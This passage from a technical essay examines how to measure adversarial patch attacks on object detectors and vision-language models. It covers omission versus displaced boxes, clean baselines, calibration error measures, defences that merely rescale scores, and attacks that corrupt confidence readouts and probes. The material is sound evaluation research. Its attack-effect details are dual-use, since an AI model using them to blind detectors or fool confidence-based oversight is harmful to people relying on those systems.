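The form of each model's output largely explains the differences. YOLO11s drops a box when its score is too low, so an attack on the score removes the box. InternVL3-2B starts its answer with a token that determines whether a box follows, so suppressing that token also removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it detects the person, so the attack can only move the box. But the form of the output doesn't explain why InternVL3-2B mostly omitted boxes on the validation photographs and mostly displaced them on the Waymo ones.

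The correct-class score $s_c$ cannot distinguish these failures on a detector. Suppose GDINO-Base outputs a "person" box at 0.90 on the patch and nothing on the person. If the researcher reads $s_c$ only from boxes that match the person, it is zero, just as it would be if the detector had returned no boxes. If the researcher takes the highest "person" score in the image, $s_c$ is 0.90 and the attack appears to have failed. The best-wrong-class score doesn't help, because the label is right and only the position is wrong.

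A loose matching rule can assign the patch's confidence to the person, just as taking the highest score in the image can. The patch is half as wide as a standing person. If the person's box is two and a half times as tall as it is wide, a box on the patch has an IoU of exactly 0.10 with it, so a rule that accepts an IoU of 0.10 would count the patch's box as a detection of the person.

Liang and colleagues consider substitution and displacement more dangerous than omission, because a later system can detect that it has received no box but may not be able to tell a misplaced box from a correct one. That holds for a robot that has requested a particular person's location. It is less convincing for a car, because a detector should also return no boxes for an empty road, and a misplaced box on a pedestrian's chest might still make the car brake.

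"Displacement" also covers small errors, such as an upper-body box with an IoU of 0.45. When Liang and colleagues raised the required IoU from 0.5 to 0.9, the failure rate of Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 95.6%, with no omissions. Most of the boxes that failed at 0.9 had passed at 0.5. Recording the IoU of each misplaced box would show which ones missed the person entirely.

### Leaving out what the detector misses anyway

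Another way to remove natural misses is to leave them out before the attack. In their digital tests, Mei and colleagues use the detector's own output on the clean images as the correct answer, as Thys and colleagues did. Clean AP is therefore 100%, and an aircraft the detector never found cannot count as hidden. But false alarms also become correct answers. If the detector mistakes a shed for an aircraft and the patch prevents this, AP falls even though the output has improved.

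Phute and colleagues left out the 14 of their 100 simulated configurations in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The reported success rate is 46.5%, but it would be 54% if these counted as successes and 40% if they counted as failures. Six of the 14 were benches, so the 50% success rate for benches comes from only four configurations.

The rule excludes a configuration only if its clean AP is zero. It would keep one with a clean AP of 0.40, even though an AP below 0.5 counts as a successful attack and this configuration is below 0.5 before any attack. Requiring a clean AP of at least 0.5 would fix this, as would judging every configuration by how far its AP falls from the clean value.

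A perfect clean result can be the wrong baseline, because random noise can also lower the score. DETR had an AP of 1.00 for the simulated car in its normal paint in all nine weather conditions. A random-noise texture lowered AP to below 0.5 in five of them, including dusk and heavy rain, and would have counted as a successful attack each time. The optimised texture reduced AP to zero in all nine, so its advantage over noise is clearest in conditions such as noon and light fog, where the noise left AP at 1.00.

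### What to state with a confidence figure

A few sentences can make an average interpretable, as in this invented report on a test of a patch on car roofs. With a plain grey patch the same size as the adversarial one, the detector found 180 of 200 cars at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and an IoU of at least 0.5. On those 180 cars, the average correct-class score was 0.86 with the grey patch and 0.31 with the adversarial one. The scores are from before NMS, each box could match only one car, and a car without a matching box counted as zero. With the adversarial patch, the detector missed 120 of the 180 cars, and in 25 of those cases it reported a "car" box that matched no car.

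From this, a reader can calculate that the conditional success rate was 67% and that about one lost car in five left a misplaced box behind. Neither figure can be calculated from the average of 0.31. The 20 cars that the detector missed under the grey patch also need a mention, because a patch tested only on easy cars may look weaker or stronger than it would on all of them.

An outdoor test compares two separate sets of frames, so the researcher should also give the distances and the number of frames for each set. The detection rate for Lu and colleagues' clean prints fell from 65% to 28% over one metre, so filming the two sets at slightly different distances could produce a large difference in confidence without any attack.

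## Whether scores can be compared between detectors

Two detectors can report the same boxes and still show different score drops under the same attack. Suppose one sigmoid detector is a copy of another, except that it halves every logit before the sigmoid. A score exceeds 0.5 exactly when its logit is positive, and halving a logit doesn't change its sign, so at a threshold of 0.5 the two detectors report the same boxes on every image. They also rank boxes in the same order, so their AP is the same. If an attack lowers the original detector's logit for a stop sign from 6 to 2, its score falls from 0.998 to 0.881, a drop of 0.117. The copy's logit falls from 3 to 1, so its score falls from 0.953 to 0.731, a drop of 0.222. Measured by the fall in the correct-class score, the attack looks nearly twice as strong on the copy.

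At other thresholds, the original and the copy can disagree. At 0.80, for example, the original still reports the attacked sign but the copy does not. The copy would need a threshold of about 0.67 to report the same boxes as the original does at 0.80.

Researchers rescale real detectors in much the same way. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, use Platt scaling, which replaces each score $p$ with

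$$p' = \sigma\big(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + b\big)$$

Here $\sigma^{-1}$ turns the score back into a logit, and the researcher fits $a$ and $b$ on held-out images. The halved copy has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0$. On Deformable DETR, Platt scaling left AP at 44.1 but cut the average gap between the scores and the detector's actual precision from 12.8 to 0.9 percentage points. An attack study could report different falls in confidence for the scaled and unscaled versions of this detector, although both rank the same boxes in the same order.

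### What the scores mean on different detectors

Under softmax, the correct-class score depends on the detector's other labels. With logits of 3 for "dog" and 0 for background, the dog score is 0.95. Adding a "wolf" label with a logit of 2.5 lowers the dog score to 0.60 before any attack. With independent sigmoids, the dog score would be 0.95 in both cases.

Some scores also include a localisation confidence, which estimates how well the box fits. Oksuz and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification*, note that many recent detectors combine this estimate, such as a predicted IoU, with the class confidence. If a detector multiplies the two, a lower predicted IoU reduces all three scores, just as lower objectness does.

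Open-vocabulary detectors score the similarity between an image region and a text prompt. Liang and colleagues attacked these detectors by minimising that similarity. The best-wrong-class score depends on which labels the researcher uses as prompts. If the only prompt is "person", there is no wrong label to score. Adding "mannequin" could produce a high best-wrong-class score on a clean photograph. A target-class score exists only if the attacker's chosen label is among the prompts.

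### Tying scores to precision

Calibration gives scores a common meaning by tying them to how often the detector is right. If a detector is calibrated, about 90 of every 100 detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, measure departures from this with the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE). The researcher sorts detections into $N$ bins by score, then compares each bin's average score with its precision:

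$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|I(n)|}{|\mathcal{D}|}\,\big|\text{prec}(n) - \text{conf}(n)\big|$$

Here $|I(n)|$ is the number of detections in bin $n$, and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the total number of detections. For example, if 60 detections have an average confidence of 0.90 and 48 are correct, the gap is 0.10. If another 40 have an average confidence of 0.50 and 22 are correct, the gap is 0.05. The D-ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%. The full version also bins detections by box position and size, because Küppers and colleagues found larger errors near the edges of the image.

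The measured calibration error depends on what counts as a correct box. On COCO, Küppers and colleagues measured a D-ECE of 19.2% for Faster R-CNN and 11.7% for R-FCN, another two-stage detector, when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.6. At an IoU of 0.75, the same scores gave errors of 32.5% and 26.1%. The stricter rule can also change how detectors compare. In *Beyond Classification* (2023), Faster R-CNN and FCOS had similar calibration errors on PASCAL VOC at an IoU of 0.5, but FCOS had a much lower error at 0.75. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that IoU is a poor basis for calibration when objects are very small. If a person's box is 8 pixels square, a 3-pixel shift lowers the IoU to 0.45.

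Oksuz and colleagues built the fit of the box into their measure, the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE). It compares the average score in each bin with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. With $K$ labels and $J$ bins,

$$\text{LaECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{|\mathcal{D}^c_j|}{|\mathcal{D}^c|}\,\Big|\bar{p}^{\,c}_j - \text{precision}^c(j)\times\overline{\text{IoU}}^{\,c}(j)\Big|$$

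where $\mathcal{D}^c_j$ is the set of detections of label $c$ in bin $j$, and $\bar{p}^{\,c}_j$ is their average score. Averaging over labels prevents the commonest ones from dominating the result.

D-ECE and LaECE can disagree about whether a score is too high or too low. Take a bin with an average score of 0.80, a precision of 0.90 and an average IoU of 0.85. The detector is under-confident by D-ECE, because 0.80 is below the precision, but slightly over-confident by LaECE, because 0.80 is above the precision times the IoU, 0.765. The same Platt scaling cut D-ECE from 12.8% to 0.9% but raised LaECE from 13.2% to 16.3%. A study that calls its detectors "calibrated" therefore needs to say which measure it used.

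Detectors with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on COCO with a version of LaECE that compares the score directly with IoU, and found errors from 10.6% to 34.4%. UP-DETR had the largest error and an AP of 42.9, while PAA had an error of 15.9% with almost the same AP, 43.2. Isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones, reduced all 14 errors to between 6.7% and 8.9%. After that correction, a score of 0.8 means roughly the same on each detector, at least on clean images like those used to fit the curve.

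Calibration still doesn't account for missed objects. Küppers and colleagues explain that a missed object has no score in a detector's output, so a researcher with access only to that output can calibrate against precision but not recall. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the same drawback for LaECE. If an attack hides 90 of 100 pedestrians and leaves ten boxes with accurate scores, D-ECE can be close to zero.

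A well-calibrated top label also doesn't guarantee that the labels below it are well calibrated. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) criticises calibration plots that include only each box's highest score, and recommends checking each class individually. This matters for the wrong-class scores because a wrong class such as "umbrella" may be far below the top label until the attack succeeds.

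### When the images change

Calibration describes an average over a set of images, so it can fail on a different set. The survey *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that scores often become too high or too low when conditions change, and that the error can vary by class, object size or region of the image. In *Ev-YOLO* (2026), a standard YOLO model trained on one collection of street images, KITTI, became substantially over-confident on two others.

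Fitting a correction on images from a different dataset can make calibration worse. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression for Deformable DETR on Objects365, a separate photograph dataset, and then measured D-ECE on COCO. D-ECE was 14.2%, compared with 12.8% without any correction. Fitting the curve on COCO images reduced it to 1.3%.

Scores do carry information under ordinary image corruption. Oksuz and colleagues averaged 1 minus the score over the three most confident detections in each image and found that this uncertainty grew with the severity of the corruption, although the corruptions were not chosen for their effect on the score.

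An attacker changes images specifically to change the scores, so scores that are accurate probabilities on clean images can be wrong on attacked ones. Suppose that on clean images, 10% of the boxes with a "person" score of 0.10 contain a person. A suppression attack then lowers the scores of 1,000 real pedestrians to 0.10. All of those boxes contain a person, so the score is too low by 90 percentage points. An attack that raises the "umbrella" score to 0.90 on 1,000 stop signs causes the opposite error, because none of them is an umbrella. A fall from 0.90 to 0.10 still shows whether software with a score threshold will keep the box, but it doesn't mean that a person is less likely to be there.

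Two studies of image classifiers show both overconfidence and underconfidence under attack, though neither tested an object detector. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) attacked a system that judges whether a picture is real or synthetic, and the system's calibration error rose to about 25%, mostly through confident mistakes. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows two altered copies of a photograph of a Samoyed dog, made under the same limit on pixel changes. The classifier gave one copy a wrong label with 76% confidence and the other the correct label with only 2.3% confidence.

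### Defences that flatten the scores

A defence can make an attack look weaker just by compressing the scores. For example, an attack that lowers an object's logit from 3 to −3 lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.05. If a defence divides every logit by four, the score drops only from 0.68 to 0.32. The drop shrinks from 0.91 to 0.36, although the defended detector ranks every box as before and still misses the object at a threshold of 0.5.

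Counting outcomes at a fixed threshold can lead to the same mistake. At a threshold of 0.25, the original detector misses the attacked object and the defended one reports it. But the defended detector at 0.25 keeps the same boxes as the original would at about 0.012, so it would also report many weak boxes on clean images, most of them probably false alarms.

Lowering all the scores can also reduce the measured fall. If a defence subtracts 3 from every logit, the object scores 0.50 on the clean image and almost zero under attack. The fall is 0.50 instead of 0.91, even though the defence has made the detector worse at finding the object in both images.

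ARMOR, the defence for detecting cars from above, raised average confidence under the defence-aware patch from 0.14 to 0.62 compared with ordinary retraining, but raised AP only from 0.95 to 0.97. On clean images, average confidence was 0.96 for the ordinary detector and 0.92 for ARMOR. Multiplying the ordinary detector's logits by 0.39 and adding 1.2 would turn a score of 0.96 into 0.92 and one of 0.14 into 0.62. Averages don't transform exactly as single scores do, so this doesn't prove that ARMOR only rescaled the scores. But an AP of 0.95 means that at some threshold, the ordinary detector found at least 80% of the patched cars with a precision of at least 75%. To learn how much ARMOR adds to lowering the threshold, a researcher would need to count the ordinary detector's false alarms on clean images at that threshold.

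### Models that return no score

A vision-language model that returns boxes without confidences has none of the three scores. Liang and colleagues attacked such models by lowering a token likelihood. This is also a number between 0 and 1, but it measures how likely the model is to begin a box, not how likely the box is to be right.

The wording of the prompt affects the results for these models much as a threshold does for a detector. With the same patch, MiniCPM-V 4.6 failed on 9.2% of images under the prompt used to train the patch, the lowest rate of the eleven models, but on 42.7% under another wording of the same request. Rewording the prompt lowered InternVL3-2B's failure rate from 57.7% to 28.0%.

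A researcher could try to recover a score from inside such a model, for example from the probability of the words it writes. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) tested how well such readouts withstand an attack. Their study covers answering questions about images, not object detection. They used four models, three sets of questions and seven confidence readouts, including token probabilities and small classifiers (probes) trained on the model's internal activations.

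The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels and could not change the model's answer. Within those limits, the attack lowered confidence in correct answers and raised it in wrong ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The median AUROC over the seven readouts was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images, depending on the model and question set, and at most 0.09 under attack. The attack pushed AUROC below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 combinations of readout, model and question set.

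For those results, the attacker knew which answers were correct. In a second test on two of the readouts, the attacker instead lowered confidence wherever it was high and raised it wherever it was low. The median AUROC still fell below 0.5 for every model and question set, though only to between 0.29 and 0.44.

Training the probes to resist the attack made them less informative on clean images. On Gemma-3-12B, a lightly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. Stronger training raised the AUROC under attack to 0.385 but lowered the clean AUROC to 0.629. A detector defence that flattens the scores has the same problem, since a score that hardly responds to the image is difficult to attack but also of little use. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained only the probes, so a defence that also trains the models might do better.

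The result doesn't transfer directly to detectors, because a detector's score also determines whether it reports the box. But an attack could still change scores above the threshold without changing which boxes are reported. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, it could lower a correct-class score from 0.99 to 0.51, or raise a false alarm's score from 0.51 to 0.99. This would affect software that uses the scores to decide which detections to trust, but it wouldn't change a count of lost objects.

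### Putting two detectors on one scale

The copy with halved logits is a useful test for any remedy, since a good measure should give the same result for both detectors. The table is based on the assumption that the original detector's logits for clean objects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. The copy's logits then have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.

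| Measure of the attack on the stop sign | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in score | 0.117 | 0.222 |
| Share of clean score kept | 88% | 77% |
| Fall in logit | 4 | 2 |
| Fall in logit, in standard deviations | 2 | 2 |
| Share of clean objects that score lower | 2% | 2% |
| Detected at the threshold that keeps 90% of clean objects | No (0.97) | No (0.85) |

Dividing by the clean score, as the objectness score ratio does, adjusts for objects that start at different scores. It doesn't correct for the scale of the detector's logits, so the attack still looks stronger on the copy.

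The plain fall in logits has the opposite error and makes the attack look stronger on the original. It avoids the compression of scores near 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if one detector adds a constant to every logit. Dividing the fall by the standard deviation of the clean logits also corrects for scale. But this works only when the two sets of logits differ by a constant factor and a constant shift, and isotonic regression can change scores in more complicated ways. Published scores are often too coarse to convert to logits, because 0.998 and 0.999 correspond to logits of 6.2 and 6.9. A missed object recorded as zero has no finite logit. On a softmax detector, a logit computed from the score still depends on the competing labels.

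Rescaling the scores doesn't change their ranks as long as it preserves their order. A researcher can report, for example, that the attacked sign scores below 98% of clean signs. But a rank doesn't show whether the detector still reports the object, and it exaggerates small changes when most clean scores are close together. Once an object scores below every clean one, a stronger attack cannot lower its rank further. Rank measures can also stay high when a system makes many wrong decisions. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, the chance that the system ranked a synthetic picture above a real one fell only from 0.997 to 0.938 under attack, while the share of synthetic pictures it accepted as real rose from 1.0% to 35.6%.

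Researchers can set each detector's threshold so that all the detectors have the same precision, or the same recall, on clean images before the attack. The comparison then reflects which detections the software would receive. These thresholds can differ widely. Oksuz and colleagues used a measure that penalises misses, false alarms and badly fitting boxes, and found that the best threshold on COCO was around 0.30 for ATSS, a one-stage detector, and 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. If an attack left a pedestrian with a score of 0.50 on both, ATSS would still report the person and Faster R-CNN would not.

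Matching thresholds also helps show when a defence only flattens the scores, because its threshold moves with them. Detectors with matched thresholds can still differ in other ways. At a precision of 90%, one might find 80% of pedestrians and another only 60%, so each detector's success rate should still include only the people it found before the attack. The result can also depend on the operating point. In the table, both detectors miss the sign at the threshold that keeps 90% of clean objects, but both would report it at the one that keeps 99%. For a targeted attack, the threshold for the target class needs matching as well, since a detector may score umbrellas on a different scale from stop signs.

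Detectors matched on clean images may not stay matched under attack. Khanmohammadi and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 10% of wrong answers on clean images. Under attack, the same threshold accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. Two detectors with equal precision on clean images may also produce very different numbers of false alarms on attacked images, so the researcher has to count those false alarms separately.

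A vision-language model that returns no scores has no threshold to adjust, but the researcher can adjust the detectors' thresholds to match it. If the model finds 90% of the people in clean photographs, the researcher can set each detector's threshold so that it also finds 90%, then compare how many of those people the model and each detector miss under attack.
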